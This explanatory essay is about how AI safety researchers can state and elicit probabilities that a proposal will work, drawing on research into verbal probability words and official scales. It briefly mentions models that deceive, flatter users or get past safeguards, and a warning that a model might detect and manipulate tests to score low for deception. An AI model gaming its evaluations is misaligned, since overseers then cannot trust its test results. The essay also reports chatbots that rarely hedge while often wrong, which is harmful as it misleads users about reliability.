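# How AI safety researchers should express and elicit confidence in proposed solutions

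## Judgments about whether a safety proposal will work

Much AI safety research proposes ways to train, test or supervise models. Other people must decide whether to work on a proposal, fund it or rely on it, usually before anyone can know whether it works. So they ask the people who understand it best how likely it is to succeed, and they act on the answer. People in other fields, including weather forecasting, engineering and medicine, have had to do the same for decades, and most of the research on how to elicit and express such judgments comes from outside AI.

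An *alignment approach* is a proposed method for making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Many approaches target one kind of failure at a time. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). On public benchmarks, the best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and hosted the work through its fellowship programme, cautioned that behavioural tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment and that the team did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

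The running example is a simpler, invented case. A researcher has devised a training method meant to reduce deceptive answers, which are answers that a model has reason to think are false. A colleague asks how good the method is, and the researcher replies that it "will probably work".

### Who acts on the answer

Other researchers may be the first to act on that reply, since they have to choose which projects to join, but they judge proposals differently. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the final set of 92 pairs kept only preferences they had marked as strongly held. Even so, human agreement was an estimated 77%, where chance would give 50%. This figure covers the easier cases, and it measures agreement on which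 of two proposals is better, a less demanding question than whether either would succeed.

Funders depend on the same kind of judgment. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* (Brownstein, Louis and colleagues, 2019) describes grant review as a stage at which outside experts weed out studies that lack strong support. But funders can accept being wrong often. A 30% chance that a method will work may be high enough to justify funding a year's work on it, yet far too low to justify releasing a model that depends on it.

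A developer deciding on a release has to judge whether the whole system is safe, and the method is only one part of that system. One way to do this is with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" requires, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case applies. In the running example, an objective might be that the model will not mislead users in ways that lead to grave harm. The argument would rely partly on the training method, the evidence would include the method's test results, and the scope would name the version of the model and the people with access to it.

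Buhl and colleagues assume the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. They also want the developer to explain how sure it is of each claim. In their illustrative sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The author's "probably" is too imprecise for an argument that has to meet such a strict threshold.

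Typically the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They think that AI researchers have adopted the name without much of the method. Engineers in older industries build the case from the first design to decommissioning, whereas AI safety cases mostly try to justify a finished model at the point of release. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its makers took during development, and testing it without a crash is only one step in showing this. If they are right, the time to press the author on "probably" is before training, while the developer can still choose another method. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that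 safety cases are effective, although practitioners mostly believe that they are.

In a *risk report*, an AI developer argues how large the risk from its models is. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the report covers what the models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place, and it weighs the risks against the benefits. In the policy, Anthropic expects that as risks become harder to rule out, a developer's argument will need, among other things, evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive users. A working version of the method in the running example would belong in that part of the argument.

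The conclusions of these reports can be very short. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates the overall risk of sabotage by AI models as "very low but not negligible" and concludes that the company's development and deployment of AI to date passed a societal cost-benefit test. By August, Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). The August report also disclosed that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best existing one.

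A company that writes a risk report has a stake in its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research centre for AI governance, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review is the obvious check. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* along with an internal review and an independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request external reviews and to approve the choice of reviewers. The company's policy recommends going further across the industry, with third parties, probably governments in the end, deciding which developers must provide safety arguments and which arguments are good enough.

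### Probability for things that happen once

A 70% chance that the author's method will work is hard to interpret as a frequency. One tradition defines a coin's probability of landing heads as the share of heads in a series of tosses. By that definition, a coin tossed exactly once has either a 0% or a 100% probability of heads, whatever its bias. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists elections, wars and the early history of the universe among the events that raise it. The training method raises it too, because a developer will apply the method to a particular new model only once, so its success rate will be either 0% or 100%.

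How often similar methods have worked is useful evidence about the method's chances, but it is not the same as those chances. The method belongs to many groups, such as methods against deception, methods that did well on small models, and methods from authors with a good record. Each group may have a different success rate, and the rates alone do not show which group is the right one to use.

The mathematician Richard von Mises held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person. But he defined probability over infinite sequences, so by that standard the phrase has no meaning for a million people either. His view also doesn't help a developer who must soon decide whether to rely on a safety method.

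For such decisions, the suitable meaning of *probability* is a person's degree of belief, from 0 to 100%, that a stated claim is true. Betting makes this definition precise. For example, a bet might pay one dollar if the method works and nothing if it fails. Someone equally willing to buy or sell that bet for 70 cents is 70% confident that the method will work.

The definition has well-known problems if taken literally. People bluff when they bet, and they may have a range of prices rather than a single one. Some prizes are also worthless to the winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who stood to collect a million pounds on a bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999. Anyone who bets on an AI catastrophe faces the same difficulty in collecting. The usual fix is to ask what price the person considers fair, without an actual bet.

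Degrees of belief are personal, but they must be consistent with each other. Suppose a researcher gives 70% to "the method will work" and 50% to "the method will fail". The researcher would then pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the method works, and 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it fails. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so the researcher is certain to lose 20 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they use it to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. Under those laws, a researcher who gives success 70% must give failure 30%.

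A person can obey those laws and still be hopelessly wrong about the world. *Calibration* connects degrees of belief with the facts. It is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives 70% come true. The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the example of someone who habitually infers from a toadstool's yellow colour that it is unwholesome. The best degree of belief for that person is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Calibration is thus a property of a person's record over many claims. The method will succeed or fail only once, but its author makes other predictions, and someone can record those and score them with existing formulas if the outcomes become known.

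### Forming, stating, eliciting, combining

When a judgment about the method turns out badly, the fault can lie in any of four tasks, which people often confuse. One is forming the judgment, which means weighing the evidence to arrive at a degree of belief. Brownstein and colleagues use "judgment" for an assessment that draws on knowledge and information. They avoid "opinion" because a person can hold an opinion out of mere preference. A researcher who says their own method "will probably work" may have weighed every experiment carefully or may simply be fond of the idea.

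Stating a judgment clearly is a separate skill from forming it. An author who is justifiably 60% confident that a proposal will work can still mislead readers by writing "probably", because readers attach different numbers to the word.

*Elicitation* is a planned procedure for getting experts to state their judgments, usually as probabilities or ranges. It is used when a decision must be made before data are available. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, argues that judgment is necessarily subjective but can be made carefully and scientifically. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, warn that elicitation should not replace data that someone could reasonably collect, and that organisers should ask only questions whose answers could at least hypothetically be checked against an outcome. If the colleague in the running example could test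 the method on the relevant model by next week, the test should be run instead of the interview.

The need for expert judgment can become routine, as it has in health care. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that appraises treatments for the health service in England, 23 of which included expert judgment. The need grows as agencies assess new technologies closer to their launch, when little evidence exists. AI developers are in much the same position with each new model.

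The last task is *aggregation*, combining several people's judgments into one. A group can do this mathematically, for instance by averaging, or through discussion until its members agree on an answer. If three researchers give the method 80%, 60% and 25%, the average is 55%. Whether that average is a better guide than any of the three estimates depends on what each researcher knows and whether they were all answering the same question.

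Alignment makes all four tasks harder, because there are few past outcomes to learn from and feedback on a new judgment comes slowly or never. The claims are often about systems that nobody has built yet, and the people best able to judge them may have a research programme or a product launch that depends on the answer.

### What "will probably work" leaves open

Because the author's sentence doesn't include a probability, it could mean 55% or 90%, and two readers who interpret it differently have no way of noticing. The difference may not matter to a funder, but it matters to a developer who plans to remove another safeguard because of the method, since the chance that the method fails could be 45% or 10%.

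Saying that a safety proposal will "work" does not identify a specific claim. It might mean that the method lowers the rate of deceptive answers on one benchmark, in the model that the author tested. It might also mean that a far more capable model, after months of further training on other tasks, still does not deceive its users when it would benefit from doing so. A sensible person could give the first claim 95% and the second 10%. Medicine has a similar gap between what researchers measure and what patients want. Bojke and colleagues note that agencies may license a cancer drug on evidence about how long patients live without the disease progressing, even when evidence about how long they live overall is missing. The gap can be worse with AI, because a model may react to being tested. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, in which case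 a model could score low for deception because it recognised the benchmark.

Even when a claim is precise, a probability alone doesn't show the evidence behind it. Suppose two researchers both say 70% and mean the same thing by "work". One has tried the method on five models and invited a rival team to break it, while the other has a single promising run and a theory of why it went well. Another week of experiments would probably barely change the first researcher's estimate, but could easily move the second's to 30% or 90%. A developer who hears only "70%" cannot tell whether it is worth waiting a week for more results.

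## How people read probability words

The author in the running example used a *probability word*, a word or phrase such as "probably" that stands for a probability without giving a number. Readers can badly misunderstand such a word even when it seems clear to the writer, as American intelligence officers discovered in 1951. Psychologists have since run many experiments to find out why.

### A "serious possibility" in 1951

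In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office, what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled answering that the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the same question of the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

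The board's answers disturbed Kent more than the chairman's surprise did. The members had worked on the text together and approved it without noticing that they disagreed. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, so the same thing might have happened in the earlier ones. No attack came in 1951, but that couldn't show whose number was best, since an event with an 80% probability fails to happen one time in five. In May a follow-up estimate, *NIE 29 1* (1951), repeated the phrase word for word.

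Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a table that matched phrases to odds. They began with eleven phrases, then decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. The next version had five levels, with "probable" at about 75%, give or take 12 points. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted writers to use it without an adjective. Some colleagues laughed at the scheme. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that it gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully someone wrote. Kent agreed that many readers would miss it, and deplored the fact. He also suspected that writers like phrases such as "serious possibility" because they sound definite without making anyone responsible for an estimate.

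A test with 23 NATO officers later showed the same problem among people who regularly read intelligence reports. The officers read sentences that differed only in the probability word and wrote down the percentage they took each one to mean. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely about most of the other expressions. Mauboussin and Mauboussin (2018), in *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, credit Kent with this test. Heuer, in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter for intelligence analysts, charts the officers' answers alongside Kent's proposed ranges but doesn't say that Kent collected the answers.

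### How much readings differ

Twenty-three officers are a small sample, so the Mauboussins put similar questions to 1,700 people, mostly from outside intelligence and science. Collins's *Words of estimative probability* gives the ranges that contained the middle 90% of their answers. These were 55% to 90% for "likely", 20% to 80% for "real possibility" (as wide as the disagreement on Kent's board), and 90% to 100% even for "always". If "probably" varies about as much as "likely", two developers could easily differ that widely over the training method.

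More than 5,000 people took an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in which they gave percentages for common phrases and compared the phrases in pairs (Thimons, 2026, *Tidy Tuesday*). In Minton's analysis, at least half of the participants put "about even" at exactly 50%, and they also mostly agreed about "will happen" and "almost no chance". "May happen", "might happen" and "could happen" all had a median of 40%, with answers spread widely around it. Participants' country and age explain little of this spread. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, found that Americans gave estimates only about 1.03 times as high as British participants did for the same phrase, and the differences between age groups were similarly small.

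Professional training doesn't produce agreement either. In *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted*, Ott (2021) asked 131 American-trained physicians to assign a percentage, or a range of percentages, to 27 words common in medical articles. The average for "possible" was 35%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. The most common answer for "probably" was 75%, but 83% of the physicians gave a different answer. The 83% overstates the disagreement, because it counts even an answer of 70% as different. The physicians also saw the words outside of any sentence, and some objected to this.

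In *An appropriate verbal probability lexicon for communicating surgical risks is unlikely to exist*, Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022) found that members of the public interpret surgeons' expressions for risk as systematically higher probabilities than surgeons do. The team first asked ear, nose and throat surgeons how they describe risks. The surgeons preferred words to numbers but used many different expressions. The team then compared how surgeons and members of the public interpreted the ten most frequent ones. Interpretations varied a lot within both groups, and more among the public. In a third study, members of the public had to supply a different phrase for each of several low probabilities, and most ran out.

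That last result matters for AI safety, where many of the important probabilities are low. A 1% chance that a model deceives its users in a dangerous way is ten times as large as a 0.1% chance, yet many people would call both "very unlikely". Harris and colleagues advise against using words to compare risks that are all low but differ greatly in probability.

Most of this variation is between people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, cites several earlier reviews which found that individuals interpret a word fairly consistently but differ substantially from one another. One person may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. If so, asking a researcher once what they mean by "probably" helps a colleague interpret that researcher's later statements too. But the review also cites studies in which the same person's interpretation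 changed with the context.

### Why readings differ

Readers often interpret a vague word using what they already believe about the event, including how often similar events happen (the base rate). In a 1986 experiment by Wallsten and colleagues, participants took the same expression to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. By that logic, readers would take "likely" snow to mean a higher probability in December than in October. Heuer gives the example of a report that there is "little chance" of an attack on an American embassy. An ambassador who already thinks the risk is at most 1% may do very little, while one who thinks it could be 25% may do quite a lot, and each will feel that the report supports their view. Similarly, a developer who has watched many training methods fail may take "probably" to mean 55%, while a more hopeful one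 may take it to mean 85%, so neither learns much from the author.

The evidence on context is mixed, however. Ott cites a 1973 study for the US Army in which the surrounding sentence changed the numbers people assigned to probability words by less than 2%. Hashim's systematic review, *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024), describes research in which clinical context did not affect how health professionals interpreted the terms. Context may matter less when readers have similar expectations, as doctors in one field often do. Alignment researchers lack these shared expectations because they disagree about how often safety methods succeed.

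The number of possible outcomes can also change what a word means. Teigen and colleagues (2022) found that people call the most typical outcome "likely" even when its probability is low. Suppose the author thinks the training method could remove deception entirely, reduce it a lot, reduce it slightly, or make no difference. If the author gives "reduce it a lot" a 35% chance and every other outcome less, they may sincerely call it the likely result. A reader who is thinking only of success or failure will assume the probability is above 50%.

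How bad an outcome would be also affects how people read probability words. In Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), people gave a higher probability to a "possible" medical condition when it was deafness than when it was insomnia, although the two were equally common. One explanation is that doctors soften bad news and may say "possibly" when they think "probably", so patients raise their estimates to correct for this. In eight preregistered experiments with 4,143 participants, Clelland also found that people overestimate severe health risks, but the effect disappeared with proportional expressions such as "a few".

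Tact could easily distort a conversation about the training method. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people hedge more when they talk to someone of higher status and when the consequences are serious. A junior researcher who tells a manager that "it's possible the model still deceives users" may be reporting a serious doubt politely, or may mean only that nobody can rule it out. The probability the manager infers depends on which meaning they guess.

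Probability words can also draw attention to an event happening or not happening, whatever its probability. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen calls this directionality. "A chance" and "a possibility" draw attention to the event happening, while "doubtful" and "uncertain" draw attention to it not happening. To show that direction is different from high or low probability, Teigen (2025) describes two economists forecasting the price of oil. One considers it possible that the price will reach $20 in October, and the other considers it not quite certain. The second phrase suggests a higher probability, even though it draws attention to the price not reaching $20. Teigen and Brun (1995) found that people explained why an event was "possible" with reasons for it to happen, and why it was "uncertain" with reasons against it.

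A phrase's direction also affects decisions. Teigen and Brun (1999) told participants about a patient considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all participants recommended the treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help. Yet people took both phrases to mean a probability of roughly 30% to 35%. Of the participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. So an author who gives the training method a one in three chance could win or lose a funder's support depending on which phrase they use.

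Authors may not make this choice deliberately. Juanchich and colleagues (2010) found that people tend to call an event "probable" after raising its probability from 30% to 60%, and "not certain" after lowering it from 90% to 60%. The phrase can therefore show which way the author's opinion has moved. This is useful, but a reader who thinks the two phrases mean different probabilities will think that two authors disagree when both would say 60%. Kent found a related problem in his own table. He noted that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but a writer who follows the table and calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than intended.

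People could correct for all of these effects by asking each other what they mean. They seldom see a reason to, because they assume that others interpret the words as they do, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues point out in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015). Brun and Teigen (1988) tested this assumption by asking doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges contained less than 65% of them. When Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994) gave auditors a similar task with 23 phrases, the auditors' ranges contained only 56%. Both groups knew that colleagues would differ, but they underestimated by how much.

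Even people who write a text together can read its probability words differently without noticing. Heuer describes an analyst who had written that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week". When the analyst later reread the article, he put the chance at about 30%, while a colleague who had helped prepare it said about 80%. They had believed that they agreed. People can also think they disagree when their views are close. Heuer and a colleague argued for months about an important source. Heuer thought the source was "probably" genuine, and the colleague thought the source was "probably" under hostile control. When Heuer finally asked for a number, the colleague said the chance of hostile control was at least 51%. Heuer's own figure for the source being genuine was also at least 51%. They realised that they were both very unsure, and the argument ended.

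### The case for words

Average interpretations of probability words are quite stable, which is a point in favor of using them. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, by Kong and colleagues (1986), reports almost the same median percentages from physicians, medical students and other health professionals. In *Words or Numbers?* (1989), 56 British general practitioners differed a lot, but their medians for many phrases were close to those from other medical groups. Hashim collected estimates from studies published between 1989 and 2019 and proposed a standard value for each of five terms. The table shows the lowest and highest average or median estimates that Hashim found for each term.

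| Term | Lowest central estimate | Highest central estimate | Hashim's proposed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 82% | 91% | 90% |
| Likely | 66% | 77% | 70% |
| Possible | 40% | 62% | 40% |
| Unlikely | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| Very unlikely | 5% | 15% | 10% |

The figures for "likely" are close, even though they come from students, mothers, doctors and science writers over three decades. But Hashim deliberately left out terms whose interpretations vary widely, so the table overstates how consistently people read probability words in general. Only six studies met the review's criteria, and Hashim rates their quality as generally low. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies with members of the public, found that interpretations of other words varied much more. Average interpretations of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, and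 those of "common" from 34% to 71%.

A stable average tells an organisation roughly how its readers as a group will interpret a probability word, and it is a reasonable starting point for official definitions. However, the decision about the training method may depend on one manager, whose interpretation could be far from the average. Small differences also matter more at the bottom of the table, where 15% is only ten percentage points above 5% but means three times as much risk.

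Another argument for words is that people like using them. Ho and colleagues explain that words feel more natural, while an exact number can suggest more precision than the speaker has and makes errors easier to expose. But a range such as "60% to 80%" also avoids overstating precision, and making errors harder to expose helps the speaker but not the listener. In 10 of the 12 samples in the health review that measured preferences, most listeners preferred numbers, alone or with words. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which speakers in medicine and intelligence also tended to prefer numbers when precision was important, especially when the consequences were serious.

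The defenders are also right that people misread numbers. Clelland's experiments confirmed a "1-in-X" bias, in which people overestimate a health risk written as "1 in 20". People who are uncomfortable with numbers may misunderstand percentages. Even readers who are comfortable with numbers may wonder how exact one is, since speakers round and "65%" may mean "somewhere in the sixties". The migraine experiment also showed that a bare number gives people less guidance about what to do, which is a disadvantage if the speaker wants to recommend something. The researcher proposing the training method can deal with that by giving the number and the recommendation separately.

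Still, the errors with numbers seem smaller. The University of Washington's *Use numbers to explain surgery risk to patients, study says* (2021) describes a study of surgical patients' understanding, in which people drew more accurate conclusions about the risk of complications from percentages than from "common", "uncommon" or "rare". *Medicine in words and numbers* looks more favourable to words. Doctors judged twelve short patient cases on a verbal scale, a numerical scale or one with both, and their average probabilities did not differ significantly between the scales in any of the cases. But these doctors were expressing their own judgments on a printed scale, where each word's position helps to show what it means, whereas the author's colleague hears "probably" without a scale.

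### Probability words from language models

Language models now help people draft and review safety documents, but they can also use probability words unreliably. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found that the subject and the conversation strongly influenced which expressions of uncertainty the models used. Calibration also varied widely, with errors of up to 44%. In some cases, confident and hedged wording matched the correctness of the answers perfectly, but in others the models were right more often when they hedged.

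Hedging can also be too rare. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked them to identify the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but it used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its answers and never declined to answer. Models have improved greatly since then, so these error rates are a poor guide to current ones. However, one likely cause may persist, which is that models learn from human writing, where Ulmer and colleagues found that the frequency of such phrases depends heavily on the kind of text. A model that drafts a safety case might therefore write "may" or "likely" because similar documents do, regardless of how strong the argument is.

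Researchers often test a model's hedging by converting its words into numbers, sometimes using numbers from surveys of human readers. This shows whether the model's words match its accuracy for an average reader, but not what a particular board member will understand, for the same reasons as with human authors. If a model shortens an author's statement that there is "some chance" that the method will work to "success is uncertain", the probability may be unchanged, but the migraine experiment suggests that fewer readers will support the method.

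A model that reviews the document can flag a vague word so that the author can supply a number, but it cannot infer that number from the word alone. If the author thought 60% and wrote "probably", a model that replaces the word with "70%" substitutes a typical reader's guess for the author's judgment, and the next reader can't tell that the number isn't the author's.

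## Official vocabularies for probability

To make clear what probability words mean, many organisations publish a short list of approved terms and give each one a range of probabilities. Kent's five-level table was an early attempt. American and British intelligence analysts now use such lists, as does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and AI safety researchers could borrow one of them.

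### Three scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets out the American scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets a "Probability Yardstick", most recently in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

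| US Directive 203 | UK PHIA yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
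| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The directive has a second set of terms with the same ranges, in which "probable" replaces "likely" and "remote" replaces "almost no chance". ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets. IPCC authors may use three extra terms: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). All three organisations rate the strength of the evidence separately from probability and call that rating "confidence".

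The same words can mean different things on different scales. A 15% risk is "very unlikely" under the directive but only "unlikely" in an IPCC report. A 3% risk is "very unlikely" in an IPCC report, while an American analyst would have to call it "almost no chance". PHIA doesn't use "very unlikely". Its closest term, "highly unlikely", covers roughly the upper two-thirds of the directive's range for "very unlikely".

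PHIA drew on academic research to match its terms to an average reader's understanding. Its choice of "realistic possibility" is odd, though, because the phrase closely resembles the "serious possibility" that divided Kent's board and the "real possibility" that the Mauboussins' respondents interpreted so differently. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) cites the term as an example of how an official scale can make an especially vague phrase permanent.

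### Separate bands and nested ranges

The American and British scales divide probabilities into separate bands, so each term has a floor and a ceiling. An American analyst who calls something "likely" is also saying that its probability is at most 80%. Except for the middle term, the IPCC's ranges are nested, and each starts at 0% or ends at 100%. Its "likely" runs from 66% to 100%, so it also covers everything that is "very likely" or "virtually certain".

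Nested ranges suit someone who can only give a minimum probability. The researcher proposing the training method might have good evidence that its chance of success is at least two in three, but little idea how much higher it is. The IPCC's "likely" expresses that, and no term in the directive does. But readers usually expect a writer to choose the strongest term that applies, so they may think "likely" rules out 95%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that the intended meaning is not the intuitive one.

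The boundaries between terms cause smaller problems. Neighbouring bands in the directive share an end point, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British scale has gaps, so 22% and exactly 50% have no term, although PHIA marks most of its figures as approximate. Mastrandrea and colleagues call the IPCC's boundaries "fuzzy". They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

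The next table shows how the author would have to rewrite "will probably work" on each scale, depending on the probability they have in mind.

| Author's probability of success | Directive 203 | PHIA yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Likely to work | Likely to work | More likely than not to work |
| 70% | Likely to work | Likely to work | Likely to work |
| 85% | Very likely to work | Highly likely to work | Likely to work |
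| 92% | Very likely to work | No exact term | Very likely to work |

All three scales call a 70% probability "likely", but the IPCC's "likely" has a higher minimum. A developer who wants at least a two in three chance before relying on the method could act on the IPCC's term, but not on the American or British one, which could mean a probability of only 55%.

The difference may matter more when the author describes the risk of failure. If the method has an 85% chance of success, an American analyst would call failure, at 15%, "very unlikely". A developer used to IPCC reports would take this to mean at most 10%, and might remove another safeguard as a result.

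### Whether readers follow the definitions

An official definition only helps if readers use it. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether they do, with 223 people at an American university. Participants read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered, and estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each probability term.

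Without numbers in the text, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range, mostly towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of the participants took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, to mean less than 70%. The median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Access to the table helped only slightly. Numbers in the text reduced the share of estimates outside the range to 41% and lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%.

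Double negatives may have caused some of the trouble. Three of the six sentences that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained one, such as a statement that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. But a much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), surveyed people in 24 countries and 17 languages and again found that the public's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The average for "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Putting numbers beside the words improved understanding in every sample and brought interpretations in different languages closer together. This is useful for international reports, since *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers departed much further from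 the IPCC's definitions than British readers did.

Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even with numbers in the text, only 40% of participants understood the IPCC's meaning, compared with 27% without them. People could read "greater than 90%" and still answer 75%. Budescu told the journalists that participants may have mixed in their own views about how probable the events were. A reader who doubts the author's training method might do the same with a clearly stated 70%.

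Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Directive 203. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and showed them eight sentences from American intelligence reports in one of four formats. A control group saw no definitions. A second group could click a link to the full table, and a third could hover over a term to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". For each sentence, participants gave a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate of the probability the writer meant.

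The main measure was how far a participant's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, when the directive's range is 5% to 20%. The two ranges share 10 percentage points and together cover 19, so the overlap is 53%. On average, the overlap was 32% in the control group, 39% with the link, 40% with the hover feature and 66% with brackets. The 66% is an average degree of overlap, not the share of people who understood the terms. By a simpler measure, 82% of best estimates fell inside the official range when it was in brackets, compared with 59% in the control group.

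These results are better than those for the IPCC's terms, and Wintle and colleagues think the directive's separate bands are less confusing. However, the two lines of research used different sentences and participants, and estimates are less likely to fall within the IPCC's range for "very unlikely" because it covers only ten percentage points.

### Why a table at the back fails

Most readers never look at the table, and a reader who already feels sure of what "likely" means has no reason to. In Wintle's experiment, only 47% of the participants who had a link to the table opened it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight sentences. In an earlier online survey by Budescu's team, participants clicked on the link only one time in eight.

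Even among the people who opened the table in Wintle's experiment, the average overlap was only 44%. They had to remember the definition and use it instead of the meaning they were used to. Professionals find this difficult too. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters who had learned to link particular words to particular numbers, but whose interpretations varied as much as other people's when the context changed. With a number in brackets, readers don't have to look up or remember a definition.

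Mandel and Irwin tested whether the words were necessary. Their 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, saw NATO's five-term scale, in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. The participants then read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians that gave the probability as a word, a word with a range, or only a range.

Among participants who had seen the scale with its numbers, those whose forecasts used only a word gave ranges that fell, on average, 40% inside NATO's. The average was 72% when forecasts gave the word and numbers together, and 75% when they gave numbers alone. The difference between those last two figures could be due to chance. People whose forecasts used only words gave median estimates of about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", although they had read the definitions moments before. About one in ten answered exactly or almost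 exactly 50% and gave no range around it. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people could not translate the words into numbers at all.

The forecast may have exaggerated the problem by stating that *half* of the civilians would survive, or would die, which could have led some participants towards 50% when they had no other number to use. The experiment also tested only one scenario and two terms. Still, its main result agrees with the earlier studies, and it gives no sign that readers lose anything when the word is left out.

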